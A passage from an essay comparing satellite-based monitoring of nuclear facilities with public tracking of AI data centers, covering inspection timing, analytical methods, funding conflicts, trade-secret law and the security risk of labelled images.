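The timing of declarations also matters. In 2002 Iran didn't have to allow inspections of a new plant until six months before nuclear material arrived, so it could legally build most of Natanz before inspectors saw it. A similar rule for data centers, which usually take 18 to 30 months to build, would leave the first 12 to 24 months of construction undeclared.

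Images are a poor substitute for inspectors' access. The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009, so what it knows about the new plant's centrifuges comes largely from propaganda photographs. In Iran, inspectors had returned by November 2025 to many of the sites that the June attacks had not hit, but the agency still wanted full inspections restored (IAEA 2025).

### Data centers compared with nuclear sites

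The two fields share methods and people, and differ more in the sites they study. Matt Korda, who found the Hami silos with Kristensen, helped publish the Federation of American Scientists study of data centers. Epoch AI publishes its methods, images and calculations, gives an error range and keeps a log of its corrections. By these standards, it is more open than many nuclear analysts.

| | Nuclear sites | AI data centers |
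|---|---|---|
| Number | Three large silo fields in China, a few enrichment plants in North Korea | 96 in Epoch's database and many more outside it |
| Appearance | Silo shelters in a grid about 3 km apart have few lookalikes | Ordinary cloud sites have the same equipment |
| Change after completion | Missiles may arrive unseen, but a silo stays a silo | Owners can replace the chips every few years |
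| Later evidence | Rare, and often from governments | Permits, utility records and company filings |
| Outside analysts | At least five groups at Yongbyon | Often one public tracker |

The unusual appearance of nuclear facilities helps analysts less than it seems. According to CSIS's *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026), the finished building has generators, fuel tanks and cooling units, all of which a data center could also have. Analysts suspected enrichment largely because the building stood inside a nuclear complex and resembled the facility at Kangson. Epoch similarly recognised Amazon's site in Mississippi by comparing it with one in Indiana.

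AI analysts can learn sooner than nuclear analysts whether their estimates were right. Oracle exposed Epoch's timing error at Abilene within three weeks, while at Yongbyon 18 months passed between the first image of the foundations and the photographs from inside. If AI analysts published estimates before each disclosure and scored them afterwards, they could build a record of accuracy that nuclear analysts can't.

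Analysts who track AI data centers get less outside scrutiny of their work on each site than nuclear analysts do. If Epoch's database lists the wrong chip type for one of its 96 data centers, the error may go unnoticed for months. A second team could check a random sample of the sites each year, which would take much less work than duplicating the database.

### Funding, lawsuits and targets

Foundations pay for much of the public nuclear work. FAS's nuclear project lists four foundations as funders, including the Carnegie Corporation. A fellowship from GovAI, an AI policy organisation, paid for FAS's data-center study. Commercial trackers, however, sell to investors and companies that may profit from knowing about a delay before others do. SynMax advertised that its customers had known about delays before the Financial Times did.

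Nonprofits can have conflicts of interest too. In January 2025 Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and that it should have been more open about this with the mathematicians who contributed. OpenAI's sites are among the data centers Epoch measures, though the funding doesn't make its figures wrong. Lewis is now a member of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, according to his biography on Arms Control Wonk. Readers would want to know this if he assessed a site that serves the company.

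Data-center owners are also more likely to sue than the Chinese or North Korean government. In 1970 a US appeals court held that photographing a half-built DuPont chemical plant in Texas from a plane, for an unnamed client, was an improper way to learn trade secrets that construction had left exposed. A picture of foundations that reveals the rack layout might raise the same issue. The ruling applied Texas law to a hired flight, so it may not extend to satellite images that anyone can buy. There seems to be no public case of an owner suing a tracker over such images.

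Published images could also help an attacker. On 17 May 2026 a drone strike damaged electrical equipment at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates, which then needed diesel backup power (IAEA (2026)). Nothing suggests that the attackers used published analysis, and the plant's location was already public. But Epoch's satellite explorer could help an attacker find similar equipment at data centers, because it marks substations, generators and cooling units.

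A government with its own satellites would learn little from those outlines, though a small group with drones might learn more. Trackers could delay detailed labels for sites near a war while still publishing the total power, but then readers couldn't check the count. Sharing the labelled image with a second group that agrees not to publish it would preserve some of that check.
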